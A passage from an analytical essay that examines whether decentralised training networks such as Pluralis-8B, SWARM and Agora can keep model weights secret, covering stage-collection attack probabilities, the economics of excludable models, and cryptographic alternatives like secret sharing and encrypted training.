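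An attacker might not need to do any work, because nodes send the weights to newcomers and Ryabinin and colleagues describe no check on who is asking. At two bytes per weight, the whole model in the main experiment is about 2 gigabytes, which a 200-megabit-per-second link could download in about 80 seconds. The three pieces would therefore come from nearly the same point in training and fit together well. Agora makes this harder because its operator assigns each newcomer to a stage, but contributors then have to trust the operator.

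Participants could also gain access to a stage through trainers, which relay activations between stages in the published pseudocode, as they did during Pluralis-8B. Every SWARM node runs a trainer, and Dolatabadi and colleagues note that a run can accommodate many trainers. As in Learning@home, a participant could send a stage any inputs and record the outputs without ever holding its weights.

Random routes would give some protection if nodes passed activations directly to each other. To match the inputs of stage 2 with its outputs, an attacker would need one node in stage 1 and another in stage 3 to handle the same batch. If each handled a tenth of its stage's batches, and trainers chose them independently, the two would share one batch in a hundred. In a run as long as Pluralis-8B's, which used 500 billion tokens, that would still be 5 billion tokens. The routing rule also favours fast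 nodes, so an attacker with better hardware would see a larger share.

Compression helps secrecy by making it practical to use stages of only a few layers, which gives an attacker more pieces to collect. Ramasinghe and colleagues split their model with 8 billion weights into 32 stages of one layer each, whereas SWARM's main experiment had three stages. But compression also exposes the training text to every stage, because a node needs to know the tokens in each batch to look up their embeddings. The owner of a node in stage 5 would know both the text that entered the model and the compressed activations that left stage 4. Those are the examples needed to train a single replacement for the first four stages, which would have to match only 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096. Ramasinghe and colleagues measured speed and model quality, and did not test whether an attacker could do this.

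## The economic argument for weights that no one can copy

SWARM's designers wanted cheaper training and proposed no way to charge for the finished model. Pluralis wants contributors to earn money from the models they train, and its case for secret weights starts from that aim. The fullest version comes from Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, and runs roughly like this:

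1. Volunteers will not supply enough computing power to train a frontier model, one as capable as the best that large companies build.
2. Someone therefore has to pay the contributors, and the money should come from people who use the finished model.
3. Users will pay only if the contributors can shut out people who don't.
4. Anyone who holds all the weights can serve the model elsewhere for less.
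5. So nobody may hold all the weights.

Economists call a product excludable if its seller can keep non-payers from using it. Long and colleagues treat keeping the weights secret as the way to make a model trained by many participants excludable.

### How far volunteers can go

In December 2024, Long compared the computing power of volunteers with that of a single company. Folding@home, a project that uses the public's computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 1.2 billion billion operations a second in March 2020, with over 2 million devices. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100 processors by the end of 2024, which could do almost 300 times as many operations a second. Payment seems to attract far more hardware than volunteering does. Bitcoin's miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's processors would draw.

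Bitcoin is weaker evidence that people can be paid out of a model's income. The network pays miners in newly issued coins, whether or not anyone buys a product from them, and nothing about the network has to stay secret. Most of its electricity also powers chips that can only be used for mining.

Meanwhile, groups of contributors have trained models together and given them away. When Long wrote the 2024 essay, the largest decentralised models had about 1 billion weights. Covenant-72B has since been trained with 72 billion, and its team published them, so any gain to its contributors did not depend on exclusive control of the model.

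Pluralis's own run, Pluralis-8B, had more willing contributors than places. Avraham and colleagues report that 612 internet addresses asked to join and the run admitted 208, with at most about 60 nodes at a time. Those who got in typically waited almost six hours. The rewards they describe are a contribution score and a rank on a public dashboard. Some contributors may have hoped for more, since Long had announced in 2025 that future runs would reward contributors with ownership of the model, so the number of applicants doesn't show how many would have joined without hope of profit. Meta used 16,384 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model, far more than the 60 graphics cards in this run, so it remains doubtful that volunteers could train a frontier model. The Decentralization Research Center, which mapped alternatives to concentrated AI in October 2026, found working systems in every area it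 mapped except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

### Grants, wages, tokens and shares

Grants can pay for a public model. For example, about 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries designed the language model BLOOM. Its final run took 117 days and cost about €3 million, and the team released everything. But Long argues that grant-givers decide what gets built, pay for one run at a time and may lack the computing power for larger models.

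Long also rejects a fixed wage for each unit of computation. The run's organiser would need a large sum at the start, and fees would consume small cross-border payments. Contributors would earn the same whether the model turned out well or badly, so they would be more tempted to fake the work.

Long would pay them in shares of the model instead. A contributor would receive a share in proportion to verified work, with more for early work, when nobody knows whether the model will be any good. The shares would be single-use passes. A contributor sells a pass, the buyer uses it to access the model, and the network issues a new pass to the contributors. The passes are worthless if people can use the model without one, so no one can be allowed to copy the weights.

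Shares give contributors a reason to care about quality, but they also move the risk of failure from the organiser to the contributors. These people supply a graphics card, pay for its electricity and may have to wait months for the first sale, so some would probably prefer a wage.

A project can also pay contributors in a digital token it issues, as Bitcoin does, without selling access to a model. The token then needs buyers who want it for some other reason, and its price can collapse if they lose interest. Long's passes are also a kind of token, but they give holders a claim on something useful.

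Long wants ownership that needs no outside enforcement, since contributors may be strangers in dozens of countries. But contracts and laws can also pay contributors, without keeping the weights secret. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment to the creators of training data, based on EU copyright and market-access law. A similar scheme could pay people who supply computing power. It would work better against companies that sell openly in Europe than against someone running a copied file at home.

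### The excludability ratio

Secrecy is rarely all or nothing, so Long and colleagues measure it. The excludability ratio is

E = C(copy) / C(original),

where C(original) is the computing power that the network used to train the model, and C(copy) is what an attacker needs to obtain an equivalent one, including the cost of taking part in the run. "Equivalent" means that the two models perform within a chosen tolerance, such as 0.5 points of perplexity. The definition assumes the best possible attack, so a ratio measured with known attacks is only a ceiling.

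Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and that computing power costs everyone the same.

| Ratio | Cost of a copy | Situation | Who can afford to copy but not to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | The attacker collects every shard and they fit together | Anyone with less than $100 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | The level above which Long and colleagues think a copy is very likely out of reach | Anyone with $10 million to $100 million |
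| 0.6 | $60 million | Long and colleagues' result for an attacker who holds every stage, but from different times and scrambled | Anyone with $60 million to $100 million |

The last column matters most because, as Long and colleagues note, the danger comes from attackers who can pay for a copy but not for a full training run. That group is narrow when the value is 0.6 but includes a great many companies when it is 0.1.

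A hobbyist couldn't afford $10 million, and neither could most groups of hobbyists, but Pluralis itself raised $7.6 million in its first funding round. *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on a start-up whose $400 million would pay for forty copies at a ratio of 0.1, six at 0.6, or four training runs from scratch. An attacker could also rent computers instead of owning a data centre. At Cruz's price of about $50 an hour for a machine with eight B200 processors, $10 million would rent roughly 280 such machines for a month.

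Long and colleagues were considering enormous runs, and paying a tenth of the cost of a billion-dollar run would exclude most start-ups. But for the models that crowds have trained, a tenth of the compute is very little. Pluralis-8B took 3.08 × 10²² operations, and ten L40S cards, a type that many contributors used, could do a tenth of that in about 40 days at a quarter of their peak speed.

The ratio's ceiling is also lower than the 1 that Long and colleagues assign to a rival who trains an equivalent model from the public code and data. Pluralis-8B processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a comparable data-centre run, according to Avraham and colleagues. A rival with a data centre could therefore repeat the run with about 63% of the computing power, without attacking the network. Long and colleagues measured their 0.6 against training on the same kind of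 machine, so the figure would be closer to 0.4 when measured against a network as inefficient as Pluralis-8B's.

### When a copy is worth making

Copying the weights makes economic sense for a rival only if it can afford to make a copy and can earn back the cost before better models replace the copy.

Suppose the $100 million model earns $10 million in its first month, after the cost of serving it, and that its income then falls by a tenth every month. Over its lifetime it earns about $100 million, so the contributors just break even. A copy that appears after six months competes for the remaining $53 million. At a ratio of 0.6 the copy costs $60 million, and the thief loses money even after taking every customer. At 0.1 the thief needs less than a fifth of the remaining income to come out ahead. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the price war that a copy would start.)

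Fast progress in AI therefore helps protect a model, since a thief who needs a year to collect the shards ends up with an old one. But it hurts the contributors more. If income fell by a fifth every month instead of a tenth, the model would earn only $50 million in total, and training it would not have been worthwhile even if its weights stayed secret.

Long also claims that a copy would be cheaper to serve. A network of strangers has to send activations over the internet for every word it produces. Long reports that Petals, which runs published models on volunteers' machines, reached at most about 6 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights. A thief with a data centre would avoid that delay, but companies that sell closed models already avoid it. The contributors could therefore charge more than their costs only if their model were better than the companies' models or offered something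 the companies don't.

Long responds to people who expect models to become cheap and interchangeable by citing Standard Oil, which ended up with a monopoly even though kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over thirty years. This history is a good reason to worry about who will control AI, but it gives contributors little assurance that they could recover their costs if model prices fell in the same way.

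### Trusting someone with the weights

Companies already sell access to models whose weights some of their staff can reach. They rely on access controls, employment contracts and the courts, and Long accepts that charging for a model is straightforward under those conditions. Contributors training a model together could do something similar by leaving one essential stage of it with a party they trust. Pluralis-8B came close to this because Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own nodes. Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized", and they want later versions to work without a central organiser.

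The five-step argument must therefore also assume that the contributors trust nobody to hold the weights. If they would trust a foundation or a cooperative, it could hold the weights and keep them from everyone else. Long has a reason to resist this, because a trusted host could raise prices, keep the income or close the service, and Pluralis exists to avoid that kind of control. But this reason is political and doesn't follow from the need to pay people.

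Some people also pay for models that anyone can download. The Inference Cooperative charges members from $5 a month for a chat program, a developer interface and a vote on how the service works. The models it offers include publicly developed open ones. Members pay for convenience and privacy as well as the vote. The cooperative's website mentions no payments to the people who trained the models, so this example shows that hosting can earn money without secret weights, but not that training can.

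### Whether "open source" fits

Long argues that the usual meaning of open-source AI is already wrong. Companies such as Meta release weights, but outsiders can't see the training data, change the training code or help make the next version. A protocol model reverses this by letting outsiders help train it without giving any of them all the weights.

| | Llama | A closed commercial model | A protocol model |
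|---|---|---|---|
| See the training code and data | No | No | Yes |
| Help to train it | No | No | Yes, if admitted |
| Download the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Alter it and run it privately | Yes | No | No |

Pluralis has kept the promise in the first row by publishing Agora's code and training on public data. Long thinks this openness matters more than access to the weights, since users can check what went into a model and rule out hidden tampering. In 2025, Long called the missing weights a "single compromise" that keeps every benefit of open source.

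Protocol models are less open than open-source software, whose licences let people use, study, change and share a program without asking anyone. Users of a protocol model could study how it was made, but they could not run it without a pass, adapt it on their own machines or give copies to others. Anyone with a program's source code can turn it into a working program for almost nothing, while turning a training recipe into a model could cost $100 million. Long objects that a new training run for Llama would cost millions even if its code and data were public, and the same objection applies to protocol models.

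Long also describes access to models as a public good that everyone should be guaranteed. In economics, a public good is one that sellers can't withhold from people who don't pay, but the purpose of hiding the weights is to make withholding the model possible. The guarantee can only mean that no company or government could refuse a paying customer, which may be valuable, but poor users would still need the money. Antoine Buteau's *Pluralis is a bet that AI needs a protocol not another lab*, which summarises an essay in favour of Pluralis, places the idea between open weights and a corporate service, though "open participation" would be a more accurate name for the idea.

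### Who has been paid

This kind of argument can establish that if strangers want to rely on a model for income, and trust no one to hold it, they have to make the model hard to copy. But only sales can show whether customers would pay enough, or whether a share of future income would persuade people to contribute thousands of machines.

No public run appears to have paid its contributors from the income of the model they trained. Pluralis Research lists three runs since September 2025 and describes each by the technology it tried out, the latest as a systems test. Its website still presents models "owned by the collective" as a goal. Sacra's *Community-Owned AI Model Platform* describes a related plan from Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, in which people could supply computing power, data or code in exchange for ownership stakes in the resulting models. Owning a stake would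 not in itself provide income, and because INTELLECT-1's weights are public, its owners could not charge for exclusive access. Pluralis raised $7.6 million in its first round from investors who were betting that customers would follow.

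## Calculating the odds that a coalition collects every piece

Long has promised that even a group of participants cannot obtain the complete weights cheaply. But a coalition's nodes may together receive every stage of the model during normal training, and if nodes are placed at random, we can calculate the odds of this.

Long and colleagues worked out these odds for a pipeline without their scrambling. The model has S stages and the run keeps R replicas of each, so there are R × S places to fill. In each of T rounds, the protocol fills all the places at random from a larger pool of nodes, and the coalition controls a fraction p of that pool. Whenever a coalition node gets a place, it receives that stage's weights and its owner saves a copy.

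### From one place to the whole model

1. A given place goes to an honest node with probability 1 − p.
2. A stage has R places, so honest nodes fill all of them with probability (1 − p)^R.
3. Honest nodes fill them in every one of T rounds with probability (1 − p)^(RT). The coalition therefore sees the stage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(RT).
4. Treating the stages as independent, the coalition sees all S of them with probability [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

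Suppose the coalition controls one node in a thousand (p = 0.001) and the run has 20 stages with 10 replicas each, or 200 places in all. The coalition gets one of these places about every fifth round. After 100 rounds, it has seen any particular stage with probability 0.63. The probability that it has seen all 20 is 0.63^20, or about 0.0001.

| Rounds (T) | Chance of having seen a given stage | Chance of having seen all 20 | Shortcut (pRT)^S |
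|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 10⁶ |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.87 | 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.999 | 10²⁰ |

The last column uses a shortcut that Long and colleagues use in their main text. It replaces the chance of seeing a stage with pRT, the average number of times the coalition gets a place in that stage. The two are almost equal while pRT is small, because the coalition rarely gets the same stage twice. As pRT approaches 1, repeats become common, and the shortcut counts them as if they were new. Raising the result to the 20th power magnifies this error. At 50 rounds, the shortcut gives 0.5 instead of 0.39 for one stage, which makes the chance of collecting all 20 stages 120 times too high. At 100 rounds, it gives a chance of 1 when the true chance is one in 10,000, and beyond that it gives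 values above 1.

Long and colleagues print the exact formula in their appendix and note that the shortcut overestimates the attacker's odds, which is an error on the cautious side. But the error affects their rule of thumb that an attack succeeds once T reaches about 1/(pR), which is 100 rounds here. The coalition actually needs about 340 rounds to reach even odds. Their broader conclusion still holds, because a threefold delay gives little protection to a model that people will use for years.

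After a slow start, the odds climb steeply, from 5% at 200 rounds to 87% at 500. Increasing the coalition's share has almost the same effect as adding rounds, because the formula depends almost entirely on the product of p and T. A coalition with 0.5% of the nodes would reach 87% after 100 rounds. An operator would therefore need to know whether attackers control one node in a thousand or five, and nobody who runs an open network can measure that.

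### Leaving and coming back

Real pipelines do not reshuffle all their nodes, because a node must download another stage each time it moves. But a piecewise Sybil attacker can create the rounds itself, since it gets another draw each time it returns under a new name.

The attacker is like someone collecting a set of 20 picture cards from sealed packets. The first card is always new, but once the collector has 19 of the 20, only one packet in 20 contains the missing card. The average number of packets needed for the whole set is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20), or about 72. The median wait for admission to Pluralis-8B was 5.8 hours. At that rate, a single node would need about 17 days for 72 placements, and ten nodes under ten names could finish in about two days.

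T should count only fresh placements, because a node that stays at the same stage gets no new piece from another time step. Long and colleagues count every time step of training and use, and suggest that T could run to millions or billions. They add that limits on switching stages would lower the attacker's chances slightly. The number of fresh placements is far smaller than a million, but a few dozen may be enough for a coalition to collect every piece.

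An operator cannot treat a node as suspect just because it returns, since honest nodes often do. Avraham and colleagues report that 106 of the 208 clients admitted to Pluralis-8B later rejoined. The run accepted 695 requests to join, more than three per admitted client.

### Holding every stage at one moment

A coalition with enough nodes can cover every stage at the same time, without returning. Setting T to 1 in the formula gives the chance of this.

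In a run with 20 stages and 100 replicas of each, a coalition with 5% of the nodes holds 100 of the 2,000 places on average, or five per stage. The chance that a given stage contains no coalition node is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The coalition therefore has at least one node in that stage with probability 0.994, and at least one in all 20 stages with probability 0.994^20, or about 89%.

The next table keeps the coalition at 5% and the model at 20 stages, and changes only the number of replicas.

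| Replicas per stage | Places in the run | Coalition's places, on average | Chance of holding every stage at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 1 in 85 million |
| 30 | 600 | 30 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 89% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 200 | 99.9% |

A coalition with a small share of the nodes can therefore still collect every piece. Ten nodes can never cover 20 stages, so the tiny chance in the first row comes from rounds in which the random draw gives the coalition at least 20 places. In larger runs, about 65 coalition nodes have a 50% chance of collecting every piece, whether the run has 600 places or 6,000. Cruz quotes $1.25 an hour for a suitable processor, so renting 100 nodes would cost $125 an hour.

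This exposes a gap in Long and colleagues' argument. They assume that an attacker has far fewer nodes than the run has places, and conclude that no attacker can reach all the stages at any given time. That conclusion requires the attacker to have fewer nodes than there are stages, which is a much stricter condition. The condition can fail even within the ranges they consider realistic, which are 3 to 100 replicas, 10 to 100 stages and a coalition of up to 1%. With 100 replicas, 10 stages and a 1% coalition, the coalition has about a 1% chance of holding every stage at any one moment, and a 94% chance of having collected them all after five fresh placements. Their scrambling does not prevent an attacker from stealing every stage at once, because shards from the same moment still fit together. It does make slow collection harder, since an attacker would have to see every stage within three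 consecutive changes of the transforms.

Splitting the model into more stages makes a coalition much less likely to collect every piece. If the same 2,000 places formed 40 stages of 50 replicas, the 5% coalition's chance would fall from 89% to 4%. With 80 stages of 25 replicas, it would be about five in a trillion. But activations would have to cross the internet more often, and each stage would have fewer spare copies when nodes leave.

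The coalition can also form after the run. If 5% of the owners independently save their stages out of curiosity, and someone later buys the copies, the odds of collecting every stage are the same as if those owners had colluded from the start. The honest majority that Long and colleagues assume does not prevent this, because it can happen even if the other 95% behave perfectly.

### Why time protects a model in training

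Collecting stages over several weeks works only if the old pieces still fit the new ones, and during training they may not. Each step changes the weights of every stage, and neighbouring stages adapt to each other. Stage 8, for example, adapts to the activations that stage 7 currently produces, so an attacker who joined this week's stage 8 to last month's stage 7 would be giving it inputs it is no longer adapted to. The changes are largest early in training and shrink later as the gradients settle and the operator lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

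Measurements from Pluralis-8B give a rough idea of how quickly a copy goes out of date. Avraham and colleagues compared weights saved 500 steps apart, or about eight hours. Between two saves, a stage's average weights changed by about as much as the replicas of that stage differed from one another. The run's trainers mixed those replicas freely in the same pipeline, and the model still learned. This suggests that stages copied within the same eight hours would work together about as well as the run's own nodes did, although Avraham and colleagues did not test this.

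If the attack happens during training, T should therefore include only the placements within such a window. A single node that waits 5.8 hours for each admission gets one or two placements in that time, so the attacker needs many nodes at once.

Once training ends, there is no time limit on collecting the pieces, and Long and colleagues call this the hardest case to defend. If a network served the finished model for a year with the same waits, one node could get about 1,500 placements, roughly 20 times the average number it needs to collect every stage of a 20-stage model. Everyone who held a stage at the end of training also has its final version and can decide much later to sell it.

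### Rules that make collecting harder

Long and colleagues recommend requiring each node to keep the stage it first receives. With this rule, only new arrivals add to T. However, a pipeline whose nodes cannot change stages loses much of its speed when some of them leave, as happened in the simulation by Ryabinin and colleagues.

Long and colleagues also suggest restricting all of a participant's nodes to a single stage. An owner who openly ran 100 nodes would then see only that stage. An owner using false names would get another random stage with each name, and would need about 72 names on average to collect all 20 stages. The rule also concentrates the damage when a large participant leaves. A large group of nodes left Pluralis-8B at the same moment around step 40,000. If they had all belonged to one owner under this rule, they would all have come from one stage and slowed the whole run.

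A waiting period before each placement makes rejoining slower. Long and colleagues propose a wait of two steps to stop an attacker from seeing two stages under neighbouring transforms. That is one minute if the transforms change every 30 seconds, as in their tests. This wait does little against plain collection, because 72 one-minute waits add up to little more than an hour. A one-day wait would stretch the same attack to 72 days for one node, or about a week for ten. But honest owners would also have to wait, and many are impatient. The applicants who gave up on Pluralis-8B did so after a median of 8 minutes.

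The wait also has to come before the download. Agora lets newcomers download their stage while still in the queue, which saves time but could let an applicant leave with the weights without doing any work.

Long and colleagues would also give vacant places to the nodes that have waited longest, so a returning attacker would go to the back of the queue. They argue that if the queue is empty, the attacker will probably get its old stage back, since that is where the vacancy is. That argument holds only while no other node leaves. Pluralis-8B lost a contributor's node every 95 minutes on average, so an attacker could wait for a vacancy in another stage.

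Their protocol also hides from each node which stage it holds. This prevents an attacker from choosing a stage and makes it harder to know when the set is complete, but it doesn't change the odds of receiving every stage. The order of the pieces is partly visible in the weights. Park (2026) solved a puzzle, described in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, in which a trading firm had taken apart a small network of 48 blocks and shuffled its 97 layers. Park had to pair each block's input layer with its output layer and then put the blocks in order, with about 10¹²² possible arrangements in total.

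Park found that after training, multiplying the weight matrices of a block's two halves tends to give a product with large, negative diagonal entries. A score based on this pattern was at least 1.76 for every true pair and at most 0.58 for every false one. Park then sorted the blocks by the size of their output weights and swapped neighbouring blocks whenever this brought the network's predictions closer to the original's. The error reached zero after 72 swaps.

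The network had only about 450,000 weights, and Park had all of its pieces, taken from the same moment, along with 10,000 examples of the original's predictions. A coalition with a complete set of stages would have far fewer pieces to sort, and its nodes would already have seen real activations. Existing systems don't hide the stage numbers anyway. Agora's directory, for example, lists nodes by stage.

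To stop one graphics card from posing as 50 nodes, Long and colleagues require participants to prove that they have the hardware to run a stage. Checks on the work would then keep each card busy for as long as its node stayed. Simultaneous false identities would therefore need as much hardware as real nodes, but the same card could still return under a new name. The hardware requirement also excludes owners of smaller machines, since Pluralis-8B required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

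Identity checks can make it harder for one participant to leave and rejoin to collect another stage. Agora requires every node to authenticate, and the operator can bar an identity or decline to renew its credentials. A person who can open a second account gets around this, so a strict version would require documents or something else that is hard to duplicate. Someone would have to collect and guard those documents, which is awkward for a network meant to run without a central authority. The check also wouldn't stop 70 real people from pooling their stages.

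Of these rules, only reserving a stage for a trusted host reduces the odds to zero, because the coalition never receives that stage, however many nodes it has. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest workers run the first and last layers, though their reason is that these layers handle users' data and compute the loss. The host needs enough computing power to keep pace with the other nodes. In Pluralis-8B, the two end stages held 12 of the model's 32 layers, and the machines that ran them made up about 30% of the run's pooled computing power. Everyone also has to trust the host, and the protection ends if the coalition can rebuild the reserved stages itself.

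### How real systems place their nodes

The formula assumes that each placement is random and independent, but designers of working systems place nodes where they will speed up the run. An attacker can exploit this.

Nodes choose their own stages in SWARM and Petals. According to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), each Petals server checks a directory for which blocks the other servers hold and how fast those servers are, then picks the consecutive blocks that would most increase the total speed. Petals doesn't keep its weights secret, but if a system with secret weights let nodes choose, an attacker could visit all 20 stages in 20 placements, instead of an average of 72 with random assignment.

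Assignment by a central service removes that choice, but the placement still isn't random. Agora's service, for example, sends each newcomer to a stage that is short of nodes. Suppose 20 stages have ten nodes each and the run has room to grow. Once a newcomer joins a stage, that stage has 11 nodes, so the next newcomer goes to a different one. If 20 coalition nodes joined one after another, they would land on 20 different stages and hold the whole model. With random placement, the chance of 20 nodes covering all 20 stages is about two in 100 million. When a run is full, as Pluralis-8B was for most of its length, the outcome depends on which nodes happen to leave, and a coalition would need to wait longer.

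Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe another system that assigns layers, designed at Macrocosmos before Orion-100B. A central orchestrator gives each newcomer a layer, and the newcomer waits for the next full exchange of weights before starting work. The system pays nodes for their work, so it has validators, which pick nodes at random and repeat part of their calculations. A validator copies the weights of the node it is checking, so each check can give it another random layer. Over many checks, it could collect the whole model without rejoining or using a false name.

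Nodes are not independent either. The group that left Pluralis-8B together may have shared an owner or a cloud provider that had an outage. If one party controls many nodes that appear separate, p is larger than it looks from the list of participants.

Long and colleagues also assume that the pool of willing nodes is much larger than the number of places, because they expect valuable models to attract many participants. Pluralis-8B did have more applicants than places, but only tens of them were active on a typical day. Someone with three graphics cards in the run would have controlled 5% of the contributors' 60 places.

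## Cryptographic definitions: why a layer is not a secret share

The probability that a coalition collects every stage is the probability that it gets an exact copy of the model. This calculation counts a coalition with 19 of a model's 20 stages as a failure, the same as a coalition with none. Cryptographers can divide a secret so that an incomplete set of pieces is useless, but a pipeline does not divide its weights this way.

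### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) divides an encryption key into n shares with a threshold k. This is safer than storing one copy, which can get lost, or several, which give a thief more places to look. Any k shares are enough to compute the key, but k − 1 or fewer give no information about it, because every possible key remains equally likely.

With a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, here 11, so 8 + 5 gives 2.

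1. The secret is 5. The dealer, who hands out the shares, picks a random slope between 0 and 10, say 3. This gives the line 5 + 3x.
2. Node 1 receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 8. Node 2 receives the height at x = 2, which is 11 and so becomes 0. Node 3 receives 14, which becomes 3.
3. Nodes 1 and 3 pool their shares. The height changes by 3 − 8 = −5 over two steps. In this arithmetic −5 is the same as 6, so the slope is 3, and one step back from 8 gives the secret, 5.

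Node 1's share shows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 10, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share gives node 1 no information about the secret, however much computing power it has. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve with more random coefficients.

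### What a stage gives away

If someone cuts a six-digit code in half, each holder has three digits and needs at most 1,000 guesses to find the rest, instead of a million. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* calls this kind of division insecure because an attacker learns more with each piece, whereas secure sharing is "all or nothing".

A pipeline stage reveals part of the model to the node that runs it, because the node has to multiply by the stage's weights and so holds them in readable form. A coalition with 19 of 20 equal stages has 95% of the model's weights, and each stage it adds leaves fewer to recover. Unlike in threshold secret sharing, there is no number of stages below which the coalition has gained nothing. It needs every stage only for an exact copy, since it can train a replacement for a missing one, though researchers have to measure by experiment how much compute that takes. One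 stage out of 20 is of little use, because it can't produce text and its owner would still have to train nearly the whole model. But that is a judgement about compute, and nobody has proved how quickly the compute needed falls as the coalition collects more stages.

Long and colleagues call their honest-majority assumption a standard cryptographic one, and with secret sharing it would be enough. If 1,999 nodes held shares of a secret with a threshold of 1,000, a dishonest minority of 999 could learn nothing about it. But in the earlier example of a pipeline with 100 replicas of each stage, a coalition with 5% of the nodes had an 89% chance of holding every stage. Shamir's scheme would also survive the loss of 999 shares without storing any of them twice, while a pipeline survives losses by keeping replicas, the extra copies that Shamir wanted to avoid.

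Shamir's shares are each as large as the secret, so a node with a share of the whole model would need as much memory as one holding the model itself. The network could avoid this by sharing each stage separately among a small group. Suppose the 100 replicas of each stage became 33 groups of three, and any two members of a group could reconstruct the stage. The coalition with 5% of the nodes would have a 0.7% chance of controlling a given group and a 21% chance of controlling at least one of a stage's 33 groups. Its chance of reconstructing all 20 stages would fall from 89% to about four in a hundred trillion.

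A model may not need such strong protection. Breaking encryption of the usual strength takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, roughly 10¹⁶ times as many as Pluralis-8B's training took. Anyone able to train an equivalent model from public code and data will do that rather than try to break the encryption. The excludability ratio is therefore a sensible measure for a model, although a measured ratio, unlike Shamir's proof, does not cover every possible attack.

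### Computing on shares

To keep the weights secret in Shamir's sense, the nodes would have to train the model without putting the shares together. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation. In its simplest form, two nodes hold random-looking numbers that add up to the secret. Modulo 11, they could share a weight of 4 as 9 and 6. To multiply it by a public number, say 2, each node doubles its own share, which gives 7 and 1, and these add up to 8.

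The activations have to stay secret as well, or the nodes could work out the weights from them. Multiplying two secret numbers takes more preparation, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, describe the usual method. Beforehand, the nodes receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. To multiply a weight w by an activation x, they reveal only α = w − a and β = x − b, then compute

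wx = c + αb + βa + αβ.

Working modulo 11, take w = 4, x = 2, a = 3 and b = 7, so c = 21 becomes 10. The nodes reveal α = 1 and β = −5, which becomes 6. The formula gives 10 + 7 + 18 + 6 = 41, which becomes 8. Nobody learns w or x from the revealed numbers because a and b are random, and the nodes can compute every term from public numbers and their own shares. But each multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires the nodes to exchange messages. The functions between a model's multiplications, such as softmax, take far more work because they involve comparisons, which require the nodes to convert their shares into shares of single bits.

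Hiding the weights without hiding the intermediate results would save time but give little protection. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that let the owner of the training data see activations computed with a secret adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a public model. They used the activations from one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The attacker knew all the other weights, which a pipeline node would not.

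### The price of training in secret

The published measurements come from small models and fast connections. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports measurements for training every weight of RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights, on shares held by two parties. One training step took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic over a 3-gigabit link. The backward pass and weight updates, which aren't needed to run a finished model, took almost three-quarters of the time.

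Xie and colleagues reduced training time and traffic by hiding much less. They trained an adapter of about 131,000 weights and left the rest of RoBERTa-large public. Training on 32 short sentences took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party. *SecP-Tuning* reports that training all the weights for the same task, on different hardware, took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes. On a slower link of 200 megabits a second, closer to a home connection, training the adapter took 27.7 hours. The adapter's accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training on the four tasks they tried.

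Xie and colleagues' method sent about 48 megabytes per token processed. Ramasinghe and colleagues' compressed pipeline sends about 160 bytes per token at each boundary, as 40 two-byte numbers in each direction. Xie and colleagues' method therefore sent about 300,000 times as much data, for a far smaller model in which only a minority of the weights are secret.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the traffic. One machine computes on encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Each multiplication adds noise, so after a limited number of them the machine has to refresh the numbers by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In *Felid*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-layer language model on encrypted text. A batch of 16 passages of up to 128 tokens each took 650 seconds on an H200, a data-centre processor, which was eight times faster than the best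 earlier method. Bootstrapping took about 60% of that time. At this speed, one H200 would need about 5,000 years to process the 500 billion tokens that Pluralis-8B used. The method also trains only an adapter, and the server holds the model's original weights unencrypted, because the aim is to hide the customer's text.

*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits under encryption. Ten passes over 4,800 images took about 49 minutes, and the network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% without encryption. Encrypted training can therefore preserve accuracy, but this network is tiny compared with a language model.

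Encrypting the weights would also create a key that could decrypt all of them. A network without a trusted party would need to split that key into shares and decrypt results jointly. This is much closer to the original purpose of Shamir's secret sharing, since a key is short and the nodes would not have to use it to compute every activation.

### The price of answering in secret

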